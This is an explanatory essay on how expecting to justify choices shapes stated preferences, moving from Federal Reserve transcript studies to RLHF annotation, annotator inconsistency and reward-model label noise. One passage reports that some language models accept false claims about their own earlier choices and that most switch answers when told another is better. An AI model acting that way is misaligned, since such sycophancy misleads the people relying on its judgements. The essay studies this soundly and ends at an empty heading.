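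According to the University of Texas' *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025), the chair's preferred rate change passes almost one-for-one into the final decision, while other members' preferences have only a weak effect. A member who disagrees may therefore not expect to change the outcome. In Kuran's theory of preference falsification, such a member has mainly reputation and sincerity to consider.

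### The discovery of the transcripts

Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed that the tapes were erased afterward. Staff did record over the tapes, but only after typing a nearly verbatim transcript and keeping a copy. In 1993 Henry Gonzalez, a congressman angry about the Federal Reserve's secrecy and its leaks to the markets, pressed it to be more open. Most members found out about the transcripts in a conference call on 15 October.

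Greenspan told Congress that publication would discourage members from trying out half-formed ideas, and that the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". But the Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and in February 1995 it formally extended the policy to future ones. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, date the change from the November 1993 meeting, because members mostly assumed from then on that the transcripts would be published.

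This is a natural experiment, meaning that events outside the researchers' control changed people's circumstances much as an experiment would. The committee's decision to open its records was not prompted by unhappiness with its debates, and the news surprised most members, so they had not been preparing for it. Four members had found out earlier in 1993, but the estimated effects tended to be larger when Hansen and colleagues left those members out.

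Unlike a laboratory experiment, this change had no comparison group, because the whole committee lost its secrecy at once. Other things changed in the same years. The economy recovered from a recession, which gave members different things to talk about. President Clinton appointed governors with more academic backgrounds. A 1993 article by the economist John Taylor may have made debates at all central banks narrower and more technical. Staff also began lightly editing the transcripts for readability, which might have removed short interruptions.

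### Whether members disagreed less aloud

The official votes reveal little about disagreement, so Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, read the transcripts for 1989 to 1997 and recorded whether each speaker agreed with Greenspan's proposal or wanted a higher or lower rate. In her corrected figures, voting members voiced disagreement about the rate 11.8% of the time and non-voting members 19.3% of the time, but only 7.5% of official votes were dissents. Members must therefore have voted for a proposal at least 30 times after arguing for a different rate.

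These members' public votes differed from the opinions they had voiced within the same hour, but they were not necessarily hiding anything, since their colleagues had heard them disagree. Meade suggests that a member might dissent officially only when the disagreement was large. Members might also have thought that many dissents would weaken the institution, or that they should support a chair who had to defend the decision before Congress.

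Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, asked whether members became less willing to voice disagreement once they knew outsiders would read the transcripts. They measured disagreement with Greenspan's proposals from 1989 to 1997 and found less of it after 1993. The decline remained when they allowed for economic conditions and the Federal Reserve's inflation forecasts. In a working paper with the same title, Meade and Stasavage (2004) reported the effect for the interest rate and for the "bias", the committee's signal about which way it expected to move next.

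Their explanation is that members care about their reputation for expertise, and that published debates make it riskier to voice an unusual opinion. A column on VoxEU also describes a change in the style of the debates, from frequent interruptions and "off the cuff" remarks before 1993 to more prepared statements afterwards.

The finding is plausible, but a comparison of the years before and after can't separate the effect of the transcripts from the effects of other changes. Members may have disagreed less because Greenspan had gained authority, or because economic conditions gave them less to disagree about in ways the control variables missed. Gardner and Woolley (2017), in *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations*, examined a longer period, 1978 to 2007, and concluded that the committee's leadership affected how members deliberated more than transparency did.

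The data also contained an error, which Meade corrected after two other economists pointed it out. She had originally reported voiced disagreement of 28% for voters and 34% for non-voters, far above the corrected figures. She says the conclusions of her 2005 article still hold. She does not say in her correction whether the error affected the 2008 article, which covers the same years.

Naked Capitalism's *Did FOMC Transparency Lead to Overly Low Interest Rates?* (2008), a blog post that quotes Meade and Stasavage at length, went further than the evidence by connecting the quieter debates with looser monetary policy. Meade and Stasavage said only that publication "may have permitted" Greenspan's views to dominate. His proposals usually prevailed before 1993 too, so the fall in spoken disagreement may not have changed any decision.

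### How software sorted the speeches into topics

Hansen and colleagues wanted to know more than whether members agreed. They used a statistical method called latent Dirichlet allocation, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together. Each group is a topic, and the method treats every speech as a mixture of topics. The probability that a word in speech *d* is the word *v* is

*P*(*v* in *d*) = sum over topics *k* of (share of topic *k* in *d*) × (probability of *v* within topic *k*)

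Suppose, with invented numbers, that "price" makes up 5% of the words in an inflation topic and 1% of those in a trade topic. In a speech that is 70% about inflation and 30% about trade, "price" should make up 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 1% = 3.8% of the words. The software works backwards from the words people used to estimate both the topics and the mixture of topics in each speech.

The researchers applied the method to 26,645 statements and chose to look for 40 topics. They did not specify the topics in advance, but many were easy to recognise, such as inflation, trade and commodity prices. They then picked the topics that best predicted disagreement with Greenspan in Meade's data, 12 for the economic discussion and 10 for the policy discussion. For each member at each meeting, they measured how many of these topics the member covered and how closely the member's mix of topics resembled the committee's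 average. They also used this mix to estimate the probability that the member had not voiced disagreement.

A simple comparison looks at the 19 people who were members at the time of the change, over the four years before and after it. In the policy discussion, they made 16% fewer statements and asked 29% fewer questions after the change, but they spoke 30% more words and used 45% more numbers. This looks like a move from conversation to prepared speeches. But the estimated probability of disagreeing with Greenspan rose only slightly. This fits poorly with Meade and Stasavage's result, although the two teams measured disagreement differently.

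### Newer and longer-serving members

Hansen and colleagues compared newer members with longer-serving ones to separate the effect of publishing the transcripts from the effects of other changes. One more meeting will do little to change the reputation of someone who has spent 20 years at the Federal Reserve, while a newcomer has more to gain from looking competent and more to lose from looking foolish. If members respond to publication because they care about their reputations, newer members should respond more.

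The researchers estimated, for each measure *y*, member *i* and meeting *t*,

*y* = *a*ᵢ + *b*ₜ + *c* × experience + *f* × experience × after

Here *a*ᵢ is the member's usual level, *b*ₜ is whatever affected everyone at that meeting, and "after" is 1 from November 1993 and 0 before. Experience is the number of years the member has worked in the Federal Reserve system, including years before joining the committee. The important number is *f*, which measures how the effect of experience changed when members expected publication. *b*ₜ should account for most of the effect of a recession or a new editing policy, unless it affected newer members differently.

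For numbers used in the economic discussion, *f* was −0.21. So if one member had 20 years' less experience than another, the change raised the first member's use of numbers by about 20 × 0.21 = 4.2 per meeting relative to the second's. Before the change, members used an average of about 8. The table shows this 20-year comparison for several measures, as a percentage of the average before the change.

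| Change among newer members, relative to longer-serving ones | Economic discussion | Policy discussion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Numbers used | +48% | +78% |
| Time spent on topics about data | +24% | No clear difference |
| Statements made | No clear difference | −34% |
| Questions asked | No clear difference | −52% |
| Similarity to the committee's mixture of topics | −7% | +5.5% |
| Concentration on a few topics | No clear difference | +9% |
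| Estimated probability of not disagreeing with Greenspan | Not measured | +3.5% |

Hansen and colleagues find that after the debates became public, newer members brought more data to the economic discussion and covered topics their colleagues did not, which suggests they had prepared more thoroughly. In the policy discussion, they spoke up less often, asked far fewer questions and stayed closer to everyone else's topics, which suggests conformity.

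The split fits Lerner and Tetlock's conditions for careful thought, since members preparing for the economic discussion had weeks of warning and no proposal from the chair to follow. It is less obvious why publication should have made anyone agree with Greenspan, since the new audience was the public, who would read the debates five years later. The researchers explain this with economic theory. People who are unsure of their own expertise may stay with the group because a mistake that everyone makes harms nobody's reputation in particular. People who know they are experts might instead take unusual positions to stand out.

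Committee members were already under pressure to conform before 1993. Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis bank, said in a book published in 1987 that a "young, career-oriented President who's got a family to feed" tends to be more moderate in opposing the governors. Members also had reasons to hold back inside the room. Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues (2026) find in *How Monetary Policy Is Made* that members who dissent have much less influence on policy at later meetings. Publication would have added to these pressures.

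### How firm the two effects are

The evidence for conformity is strongest for participation, where newer members' questions fell by half relative to their colleagues'. The evidence on disagreement is weaker. The 3.5% increase amounts to about 3 percentage points, in a probability that the software estimated from topics. When Hansen and colleagues instead used the disagreements that Meade and Stasavage had recorded, the difference between newer and longer-serving members was in the same direction but not statistically significant. The topic-based difference also lost significance when they sorted the speeches into 70 topics instead of 40, although its size was similar.

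The evidence for better preparation also has a weakness. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis on earlier meetings, pretending that the change had happened in October 1990, when nothing relevant took place. They should have found no effects, and almost none of the results were significant. But newer members' use of numbers in the economic discussion rose by an estimated 47.5%, almost the same as the 48% for the real change. The researchers attributed this to noise, which may be right because the estimate was very imprecise, but it still weakens the real increase as evidence. The evidence from the policy discussion is stronger, because newer members' use of numbers there fell in the pretend test and rose by 78% after the real change.

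Citing numbers also doesn't prove that a member prepared, because a member who expects historians and future employers to read the transcript might look up a few figures to seem well informed. Tetlock and Mellers raised the same worry about process accountability.

### Whether the debates became more informative

If newer members prepared more but also hid more of what they thought, the committee might have gained or lost information overall. Hansen and colleagues tried to find out which by measuring influence. They reasoned that if what a member says is informative, other members will take up her topics. A member therefore scores highly if others, especially influential members, later discuss the same topics. Academic articles can be ranked by citations in a similar way, with a citation from an influential article counting for more.

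After 1993, newer members gained influence relative to longer-serving ones. Within a meeting, the gain was 1.8% to 6.7%, depending on how the researchers measured the similarity between two speeches. From one policy discussion to the next, the gain was 0.8% to 5.5% in influence over the committee as a whole and 1.6% to 12.4% in influence over Greenspan alone. Hansen and colleagues conclude that better preparation outweighed conformity, but add that this does not show that monetary policy improved.

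However, influence between meetings is hard to distinguish from conformity. If Greenspan talks about productivity at two meetings in a row and a newcomer copies him at the first, the measure will count the newcomer as having influenced Greenspan at the second. Newer members did move closer to the committee's topics in the policy discussion, so some of their higher influence scores could have come from copying others. Only one of the three similarity measures clearly showed this convergence, and the same measure gave the 12.4% increase in influence on Greenspan.

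The measure of influence within a meeting is better evidence. It compares what a member said in the economic discussion with what colleagues said later in the policy discussion, and newer members had become less like their colleagues in the economic discussion. But the measure records which topics people discussed, not which arguments changed anyone's mind. A newcomer who persuaded Greenspan about inflation would score the same as one who only prompted him to explain why she was wrong.

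*Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez-Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2025) later reached a similar conclusion by a different method, fitting a mathematical model of members' motives to the same episode. In its estimates, published debates served an unbiased public better than secret ones, and members' concern for their careers did more good than harm. The model has to infer how strongly members cared about their reputations and which policies they really preferred, so the conclusion depends on its assumptions about both.

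The Bank of England has tried to get the preparation that publishing transcripts encourages without the conformity. Its policy committee began spending the first day of each meeting debating freely and the second reading out prepared statements. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day eight years later, but not of the first. Hansen and colleagues think this is sensible, because members have done most of their thinking by the time they read their statements.

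### Impartial reasons in public and in private

The economists asked whether an audience makes people better prepared or more timid. The political theorist Jon Elster was interested in how it changes the kind of reason they give. He argued that someone speaking in public can't easily defend a proposal by saying it benefits her, so she looks for a reason that appeals to everyone's interests, though she may not believe it. Elster called this effect "the civilizing force of hypocrisy" because he thought an insincere reason could still improve what people propose.

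Giving reasons in public could limit what a central banker asks for in two ways. A reason that supports exactly what she wants looks like a pretext, so she may have to ask for somewhat less. And once she has used a reason, she will look like a hypocrite if she drops it when it becomes inconvenient. For example, suppose a regional bank president wants lower interest rates to please local builders, and argues that rates should fall because unemployment is high. A year later unemployment is low and the builders still want lower rates, but his own argument now supports raising them. This is a form of the commitment route in which a stated reason limits what he can ask for, even though he may never have cared about unemployment.

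The committee's transcripts offer little direct evidence for or against Elster. Newer members' greater use of data fits his account, since figures are impersonal. But members were not openly arguing for their own interests before 1993 either. Regional conditions made up 8.3% of what members said in the economic discussion, where regional presidents reported on their own districts, but only 0.4% in the policy discussion. Members apparently translated local concerns into national ones before arguing about rates. These percentages are averages over Greenspan's entire time as chair, so they can't show what publication changed.

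Lobbyists provide a harder test, because their job is to pursue someone's interests. For *Deliberation behind closed doors* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Naurin interviewed lobbying consultants in Brussels and Stockholm about imagined situations that differed in how public they were. He also analysed lobbying letters that businesses had sent in confidence. If people argued impartially only because of publicity, these letters should have been full of self-interested arguments.

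Naurin concluded that people had overrated the good effects of publicity. Even behind closed doors, business lobbyists had to adapt to the norms of the institution they were addressing. This is probably because an official has to justify her decision to others and can't do much with the argument that a rule will cost a company money. A lobbyist who wants her help must give her a reason she can repeat. Naurin's results also gave some support to theories that predict more polarised positions when negotiations are public.

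His findings count against the claim that people give impartial reasons only in public, but not against the rest of Elster's argument. The lobbyists' reasons may have limited what they could ask for in private as well as in public, because an official who remembers last year's letter can point out an inconsistency even if the letter was never published. The findings also show that a confidential letter differs from a private ranking, because its writer is still trying to persuade a reader.

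### What members thought but did not say

Before 1993, members of the Federal Open Market Committee thought the public would never read their words, but they were still speaking to Greenspan and to colleagues whose good opinion they needed. Researchers can compare what members said to this audience with what they said to a larger one, but they have no record of the rate each member privately preferred.

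A fall in spoken disagreement could therefore mean that members kept quiet about objections they still held, that they prepared more and came to agree with Greenspan because the evidence supported him, or that they raised their objections somewhere else. Laurence Meyer, who became a governor in the 1990s, recalled that Greenspan visited each governor in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. When Hansen and colleagues left out the governors and studied only the regional presidents, who worked in other cities, their main results became stronger. This suggests that private visits to the governors do not explain the results, although the presidents could still have raised objections by telephone.

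Meyer's account also shows why a transcript is a poor guide to what a member believed at the time. He wrote that he listened closely to the policy debate "because it could change my mind, even if it could not change my vote". When he spoke, he was often trying to prepare his colleagues for the next meeting rather than to affect the current decision.

A confidential written ballot before each meeting, and another between the discussion and the vote, would help distinguish some of these possibilities. If the debate changed a member's mind, her second ballot would differ from her first. If she was only deferring to Greenspan, her ballots would stay the same while her vote followed his. The ballots would be useful only if members trusted that they would stay confidential, and in 1993 members had learned that staff kept transcripts of past meetings that they believed no longer existed.

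## Rankings and reasons collected to teach AI systems what people value

AI companies pay people, called annotators, to compare answers written by language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Most annotators work anonymously and, unlike the central bankers, have no reason to think that historians will study their words. But developers use the annotators' choices to teach the models what a good answer looks like, so anything that shifts those choices can also change what the models write for everyone else.

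The AI studies below provide evidence on how easily annotators' answers change, how closely written reasons match the choices they are supposed to explain, and how a shift in those choices affects a model. None of them tests anticipated justification directly, because none randomly assigned only some annotators to expect to defend their choices.

### From comparisons to a language model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators read a user's prompt and two answers, then pick the better one. If they rank four answers instead, developers can split each ranking into six pairs.

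Developers then train a second program, the reward model, to predict the annotators' choices. It gives each answer a score, *r*, and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

*P*(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

This formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, has the same form as the logit model that Simonson used for beers and cars. If A scores 1.1 points more than B, the formula predicts that 75% of choices will favour A. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. In the last step, developers adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores. No annotator takes part in this step, and the reward model scores answers that nobody has compared.

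Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, identify three assumptions in this procedure: that each annotator has a preference, that the task captures it, and that combining the choices of annotators who disagree recovers the truth. Other researchers had already criticised the third, because people who disagree may simply have different values. Ghafouri and colleagues question the first two. The research on justification also gives reason to doubt them. A hiring panel member who privately favours A but reads out B breaks the second assumption. If she had no order in mind before the meeting, the first fails as well.

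### Ratings that change when the question comes back

Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' responses by how much they reveal about what the annotator values. The least revealing are "non-attitudes", a term from research on opinion surveys. In that field, the political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. The most revealing responses are genuine preferences, which stay stable over time and across different wordings and predict what people do.

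The researchers searched PRISM, a public dataset of ratings of AI answers on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases in which one annotator had rated exactly the same answer to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart.

| Kind of response | What it means | Share of the 44 cases | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference but has to answer | 57% | Scores of 10, 50 and 100 for the same short greeting |
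| Constructed preference | The annotator works out a preference on the spot | 32% | Scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model |
| Measurement artefact | The annotator misreads or misunderstands the task | 9% | Scores of 47 and 1 for an answer that only repeated the prompt |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | The annotator has a real view that is still forming | 2% | Scores of 63 and 85 for an answer that agreed with a political opinion |

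These are shares of the inconsistent cases, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings. The researchers also classified the cases partly by content. They counted the greeting as a non-attitude because there seems to be nothing in a greeting to have a preference about, but an annotator could find the same greeting friendly the first time and tiresome the third.

In a second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were. One of them gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. When two prompts meant the same thing, an annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. The researchers also report that 36% of ratings of similar prompts were at least 15 points apart. But four of the seven pairs of prompts behind that figure differed in how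 harmful they were, so a careful annotator should have rated some of them differently.

For 18.6% of prompts, dropping the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. On average, the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half did. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes the combined labels more permissive, whereas random errors would tend to cancel out.

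That may be right, but part of the pattern could come from the scale. Someone who rates almost everything above 90 can rarely be inconsistent by 15 points, so harsh raters will tend to look consistent. Removing annotators at random would also reverse some close majorities. The researchers acknowledge that they don't yet know whether the filtered labels would produce a better reward model. Until that is known, a developer who drops the inconsistent annotators is also choosing a stricter standard of harm.

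Consistency tests also can't show which standard an annotator is applying, and this limit matters more for justification. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will look perfectly consistent, even if the developer meant something else. An annotator who always picks the answer that is easier to defend will also pass every consistency test, and a developer would treat her answers as genuine preferences.

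### Reasons for an answer the annotator had turned down

For the first of three experiments in *Aligning to Illusions*, Wenbin Wu of the University of Cambridge adapted the Lund card trick to comparisons of AI answers. He recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person chose between two AI answers 20 times, using pairs from a dataset released by the AI company Anthropic. After half of the choices, a new page showed a single answer and asked the person to write why they had chosen it. Four of these pages showed the answer they had rejected.

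Participants reported 18 of the 200 swaps (9%). Wu gives a 95% interval equivalent to 6% to 14%, which treats the swaps as 200 independent tests. But 39 participants reported none of their four swaps and the other 11 made all 18 reports, so the true uncertainty is larger.

One participant chose an answer explaining that people associate Lucifer with the morning star because the planet Venus shines brightly at dawn. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet. The participant praised this second answer as "specific and accurate".

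Most of the reasons were less clear-cut. Language models, with manual checks, sorted them by which answer they described. The reason fitted the swapped answer on the screen in 42 cases (21%) and the answer the person had originally chosen in 69 (35%). Another 71 were too vague to classify, such as "Good response. I like it". People who described their original choice without mentioning the swap may have remembered that choice and ignored the page, or noticed the swap and decided not to complain. Nine people who had reported none of their swaps described the swapping in a questionnaire afterwards.

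Wu's experiment is more useful as evidence about annotators' reasons. A developer can't assume that a fluent explanation describes what made the annotator choose. Participants didn't report 91% of the swaps, but that figure isn't the share of annotators who adopted a false preference. It also isn't an estimate of how many labels are wrong in practice, because participants had already made their choices before Wu swapped them, and real developers don't swap choices.

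Many participants probably also had weak preferences to begin with. Their choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Everyone knew after the first few pairs that they might have to write a reason, so the experiment can't show how that expectation affected their choices.

Developers increasingly use language models in place of human annotators, so Wu's second experiment tested fifteen models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. Each model compared 200 pairs of answers and explained its choices. The experimenter then remarked, falsely and without any pressure, that the model had preferred the other answer. Nine models accepted this in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases.

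Much of this resistance depended on the model's first explanation, which was still in the text it was processing. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false statement 52% of the time when its first reply contained only the choice, compared with 1.5% when the reply included an explanation. But the increase was significant in only four of the fifteen models, and six caught nearly every false statement with or without an explanation.

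Open disagreement had a much stronger effect. When the experimenter described the choice correctly but said that the other answer was much better, the typical model switched 91% of the time. This looks like the conformity that Tetlock found in people who knew their listener's views, although we can't draw conclusions about human annotators from this experiment. Still, a developer can't avoid a listener's influence just by replacing people with models.

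### Wrong labels that cancel out and wrong labels that don't

In the third experiment, Wu randomly reversed some of the labels in Anthropic's dataset and trained reward models of two sizes on the result, a small one with 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and a larger one with 2 billion. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers fell by half with 16% of the labels reversed for the small model, and with 33% for the larger one. Accuracy, the usual check, measures how often the reward model picks the same answer as the annotators, and it fell much less. The small model's accuracy dropped by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels reversed, and by 4.5 with 30%.

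A short calculation explains most of this. Suppose that a share *p* of annotators prefers answer A and that a share *s* of all labels is reversed at random. The share of labels that favour A is then

0.5 + (*p* − 0.5)(1 − 2*s*)

If 80% of people prefer answer A and 20% of labels are reversed at random, 68% of labels still favour A. The score gap that fits these labels falls by almost half, from 1.39 to 0.75. Random errors therefore make a reward model less confident, but they don't change which answer it scores higher as long as they reverse fewer than half the labels.

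The loss of confidence can still matter. Wu had another language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and used the damaged reward models to pick the best. He scored the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels, and the more labels he had reversed, the less the picks improved on a random answer. With 50% of the labels reversed, the picks were no better than a random answer, as one would expect of labels that contain no information, yet the damaged model's own scores still rose.

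Justification would cause a different kind of error, because it would tend to push people in one direction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 annotators compare a warm, tactful answer (A) with one that lists its sources (B), and that 60 privately prefer A. Reversing 15 labels at random would, on average, change nine choices of A and six of B, leaving 57 for A. But if 15 of A's supporters switch to B because a list of sources is easier to defend, only 45 remain. The fitted gap then goes from 0.41 in A's favour to 0.20 in B's, and the developer trains the language model to write more answers like B.

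One of Wu's results supports the idea that the pattern of errors matters more than their number. When he reversed the 30% of labels where the two answers were closest in score, the small reward model's preference changed on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when he reversed the 30% with the widest gaps. A labeller's wish for a choice that is easy to defend also seems most likely to change the ranking when the two answers are close.

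### Instructions, arguments and purposes

Some researchers have deliberately influenced annotators' answers. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, asked people to compare short routes taken by a vehicle on a map. The vehicle lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin, and gained 50 for reaching the goal. People can compare two routes by adding up the points each has earned so far or by judging which shows better decisions. The second method can favour a vehicle that has skipped a coin to head for the goal.

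The researchers taught the first rule to ten people, the second to another ten, and neither to a further ten. All three groups then compared the same 50 pairs. Each trained group's answers fitted the rule it had learned better than the untrained group's answers did. Everyone had learned the same point values, so the researchers argue that the training changed how people turned those values into a choice, but not the values themselves.

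In a related experiment, people saw one rule's figures beside the routes but were not told to use them. Their answers moved towards that rule anyway. This resembles the weighting route, since a number on the screen is easy to use and cite, although nobody had to defend their answers.

Training worked less well when people moved on to a new game. Those who had learned to add up points kept following their rule, but those who had learned to judge decisions did not, perhaps because the harder rule had tired them out. Getting people to follow a rule more closely also did not guarantee a better reward model, since the answers of those trained to add up points produced comparatively poor ones.

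In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) varied the arguments that people saw. They took 100 common-sense questions, such as where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and had the language model GPT-4o write arguments for and against two possible answers to each. They collected 3,000 ratings of how plausible the answers were, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). People rated each answer after reading an argument for it, an argument against it, or both.

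Arguments against an answer lowered its rating by 0.8 to 0.9 points on average, compared with ratings from an earlier study in which people had seen no arguments. Arguments in favour raised the ratings of wrong answers by almost half a point but lowered those of right answers. The team suggests that seeing an argument for something obvious makes people suspect it is less certain than they had thought.

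Part of the difference may arise because ratings that happened to be very high or very low in the earlier study would tend to be less extreme the second time, whatever people read. Comparing the two kinds of argument with each other is safer, because the team collected both sets of ratings for the new study. People who read an argument in favour gave ratings 0.6 to 1.1 points higher than people who read one against, depending on the question set and the type of answer.

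This is close to having people read arguments without expecting a conversation, which the political experiment with liberal and conservative listeners didn't test. The arguments changed people's ratings, so the second half of the search route, in which arguments change judgement, doesn't need an audience. But the questions were about common sense, and people may hold on to their values more firmly.

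Annotators also know what their answers are for. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), people played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. The researchers told some participants that their decisions would train an AI to make proposals.

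Treiman and colleagues ran five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 people playing for $1 to $6, according to WashU, their university in St. Louis. People who believed they were training an AI more often held out for a fair share, even when it cost them money and they would never play against that AI. They kept doing this when they came back and learned that their choices would no longer train anything. The researchers describe this as a habit. An early effect on people's answers can therefore outlast its cause, even when they have given no reasons that could commit them to those answers.

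The team did not ask participants about their motives. Kool said in WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* that they may not have been thinking about the future, and that the experiment may simply have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers.

If they did mean to teach the AI fairness, their answers may not have been distorted. Someone may accept $1 out of $6 for herself and still think that an AI shouldn't make such offers. Both responses would be sincere, like the panel member's separate opinions of a candidate as a lunch companion and as an employee. Developers therefore need to decide whether to ask annotators which answer they would like to receive or which answer they think a model should give.

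### Public exercises that ask for reasons

The usual comparison task collects only a choice, but OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an exercise that also asked people for their reasons. The company wanted to compare public opinion with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries and gave each person 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might disagree about the best answer. For each prompt, participants ranked four answers and explained their choices, in their native language if they preferred. They also scored a list of ready-made criteria and could write their own.

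OpenAI had a language model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political, sexual and graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. Researchers used the explanations to work out what people wanted changed. In one method, a researcher read the responses and proposed an amendment, and a language model judged whether participants' explanations supported it, opposed it or did not address it. OpenAI adopted some proposals but did not ask the participants whether the proposals reflected what they had meant.

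Because everyone was asked for explanations, the exercise can't show whether having to explain changed the rankings. Participants ranked the answers to each prompt before explaining their choices, but after the first prompt they knew they would have to explain the next ranking too. Researchers could look for an effect by comparing how people ranked the same prompt when they saw it first and when they saw it later, but fatigue and practice over 20 prompts could also explain any difference.

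*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) used data from the same study to build lists of criteria for judging answers. After ranking the answers to a prompt, each participant had rated six criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add and rate others. After cleaning the data, the team had 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria.

The team scores a new answer by adding up the contributions of the criteria it meets, then dividing by the highest possible total. Each criterion contributes its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A ready-made criterion that 16 people rated 6 on average contributes 6 × 2 = 12. One that a participant wrote and rated 10 contributes only 10, because nobody else saw it.

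The team tested these scores on 982 people, 297 of whom had not been in the first study. Each person ranked three answers to each of up to 20 prompts. Within each pair of answers, people preferred the one with the higher score a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the crowd's average ranking more often, putting about three quarters of pairs in the same order. They worked about as well for newcomers as for people who had helped produce the criteria.

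This shows that the criteria contain information about what people like, but not that they caused the original rankings. Participants may have listed popular ideas about what makes a good answer, which can predict rankings without having caused them. Nisbett and Wilson thought the readers of the job applicant's file had done the same.

The cleaning also introduces a bias. Hitzig and colleagues removed comments such as "I like this", and criteria that were "excessively subjective" or too vague to apply. They had to do some filtering, because nobody can score an answer against a criterion they don't understand. But they would probably also have removed a reason such as "something about the way he listened". A developer who trains a model on the remaining criteria gives more weight to what people can put into words, even if no participant's ranking changed.

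The "moral graph" method, which Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman proposed in 2024, starts with values instead of rankings. A chatbot interviews people about how an AI should respond to a difficult prompt, such as a question from someone considering an abortion, and sums up what each person thinks the AI should pay attention to. Participants then look at pairs of these values and judge whether a person who moved from one to the other would be wiser. The researchers combine the judgements into a map of which values people consider wiser in which situations. OpenAI's later exercises started with rankings and collected the reasons alongside them.

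The interview lets people say things that no ranking could express, and the interviewer helps write their reasons. Machine-written arguments changed ratings in the experiments by Palta and colleagues, and some of Wu's participants defended answers they had rejected. A person might therefore accept a well-worded summary of a value she had never held. The researchers could check for this by occasionally showing a participant someone else's summary and seeing whether she objects.

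### What reasons add to a vote

Despite these problems, there is a good case for collecting reasons, partly because they can expose misunderstandings. The PRISM annotator who gave 47 to an answer that only repeated the prompt had probably not read it carefully. A developer who sees only the number can't tell a careless reading from a lukewarm opinion, but even a short explanation would probably have revealed the mistake.

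Reasons can also reveal differences between people who prefer the same answer. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. All three might prefer the same answer to a question about a bereavement and disagree about the next one. In *CoVal*, participants judging answers about whether a universal basic income would help the American economy wanted evidence from real trials, arguments on both sides, or serious attention to its effect on people's willingness to work. A developer could not tell from a ranking alone which of these to improve.

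Explanations can also help with cases that nobody ranked. An OpenAI researcher inferred from one conversation in the 2025 exercise that participants would want a model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method had missed.

A reason can be useful to a developer even if it doesn't describe what caused the choice. If an annotator picks an answer on instinct and afterwards explains that the other one invented a statistic, anyone can still check whether the statistic is real. But developers go wrong when they treat the explanation as a measure of how much the annotator cares about accuracy compared with kindness, because a stated reason can't establish that.

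### Whether annotators should state their criteria first

*Aligning to Illusions* suggests that developers could address unstable choices by asking annotators how confident they are, checking whether their choices are consistent across many comparisons, or having them state their criteria before they choose. The last proposal is a sensible response to the swaps, because an annotator who has written "must explain where the name comes from" can check the page against that criterion. But Wu did not test it, and the poster experiment showed that writing reasons first can change what people choose and leave them less satisfied with their choice.

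The comparison is inexact because the students wrote about posters they had already seen, so they were trying to explain a reaction. An annotator who states her criteria before seeing either answer has no reaction to explain and can't tailor the criteria to a favourite. Writing reasons first made the judges in Liu's experiments less biased, and an annotator who first commits to judging accuracy might likewise be less impressed by a confident tone or by length.

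Stating criteria in advance doesn't remove the limit on what people can express. An annotator may write "accurate, complete, clear" and then meet an answer to a grieving user that is all three but still seems cold. She can follow her list and pick that answer, or follow her reaction, in which case the list won't have affected her choice, except perhaps to make her feel inconsistent. The proposal is therefore more promising for questions of fact or safety, where people can state their criteria in advance, than for tone, humour or tact.

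Applying a written list could also make the data look better than they are. People who use one will probably repeat their own choices more reliably, and would then pass the consistency tests that Ghafouri and colleagues recommend. They would pass even if the list contained only what they found easy to write down, and not everything they cared about.

A developer could collect both answers instead of choosing between the two methods. Annotators would make a quick choice, write their criteria, and then choose again. Where the two choices differ, someone could read the criteria to see whether the annotator had noticed an error or had only talked herself out of a reaction she couldn't explain. Annotators would soon learn to expect the writing, which could affect their first choices, so the developer would still need some sessions without any writing.

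### A test with three groups

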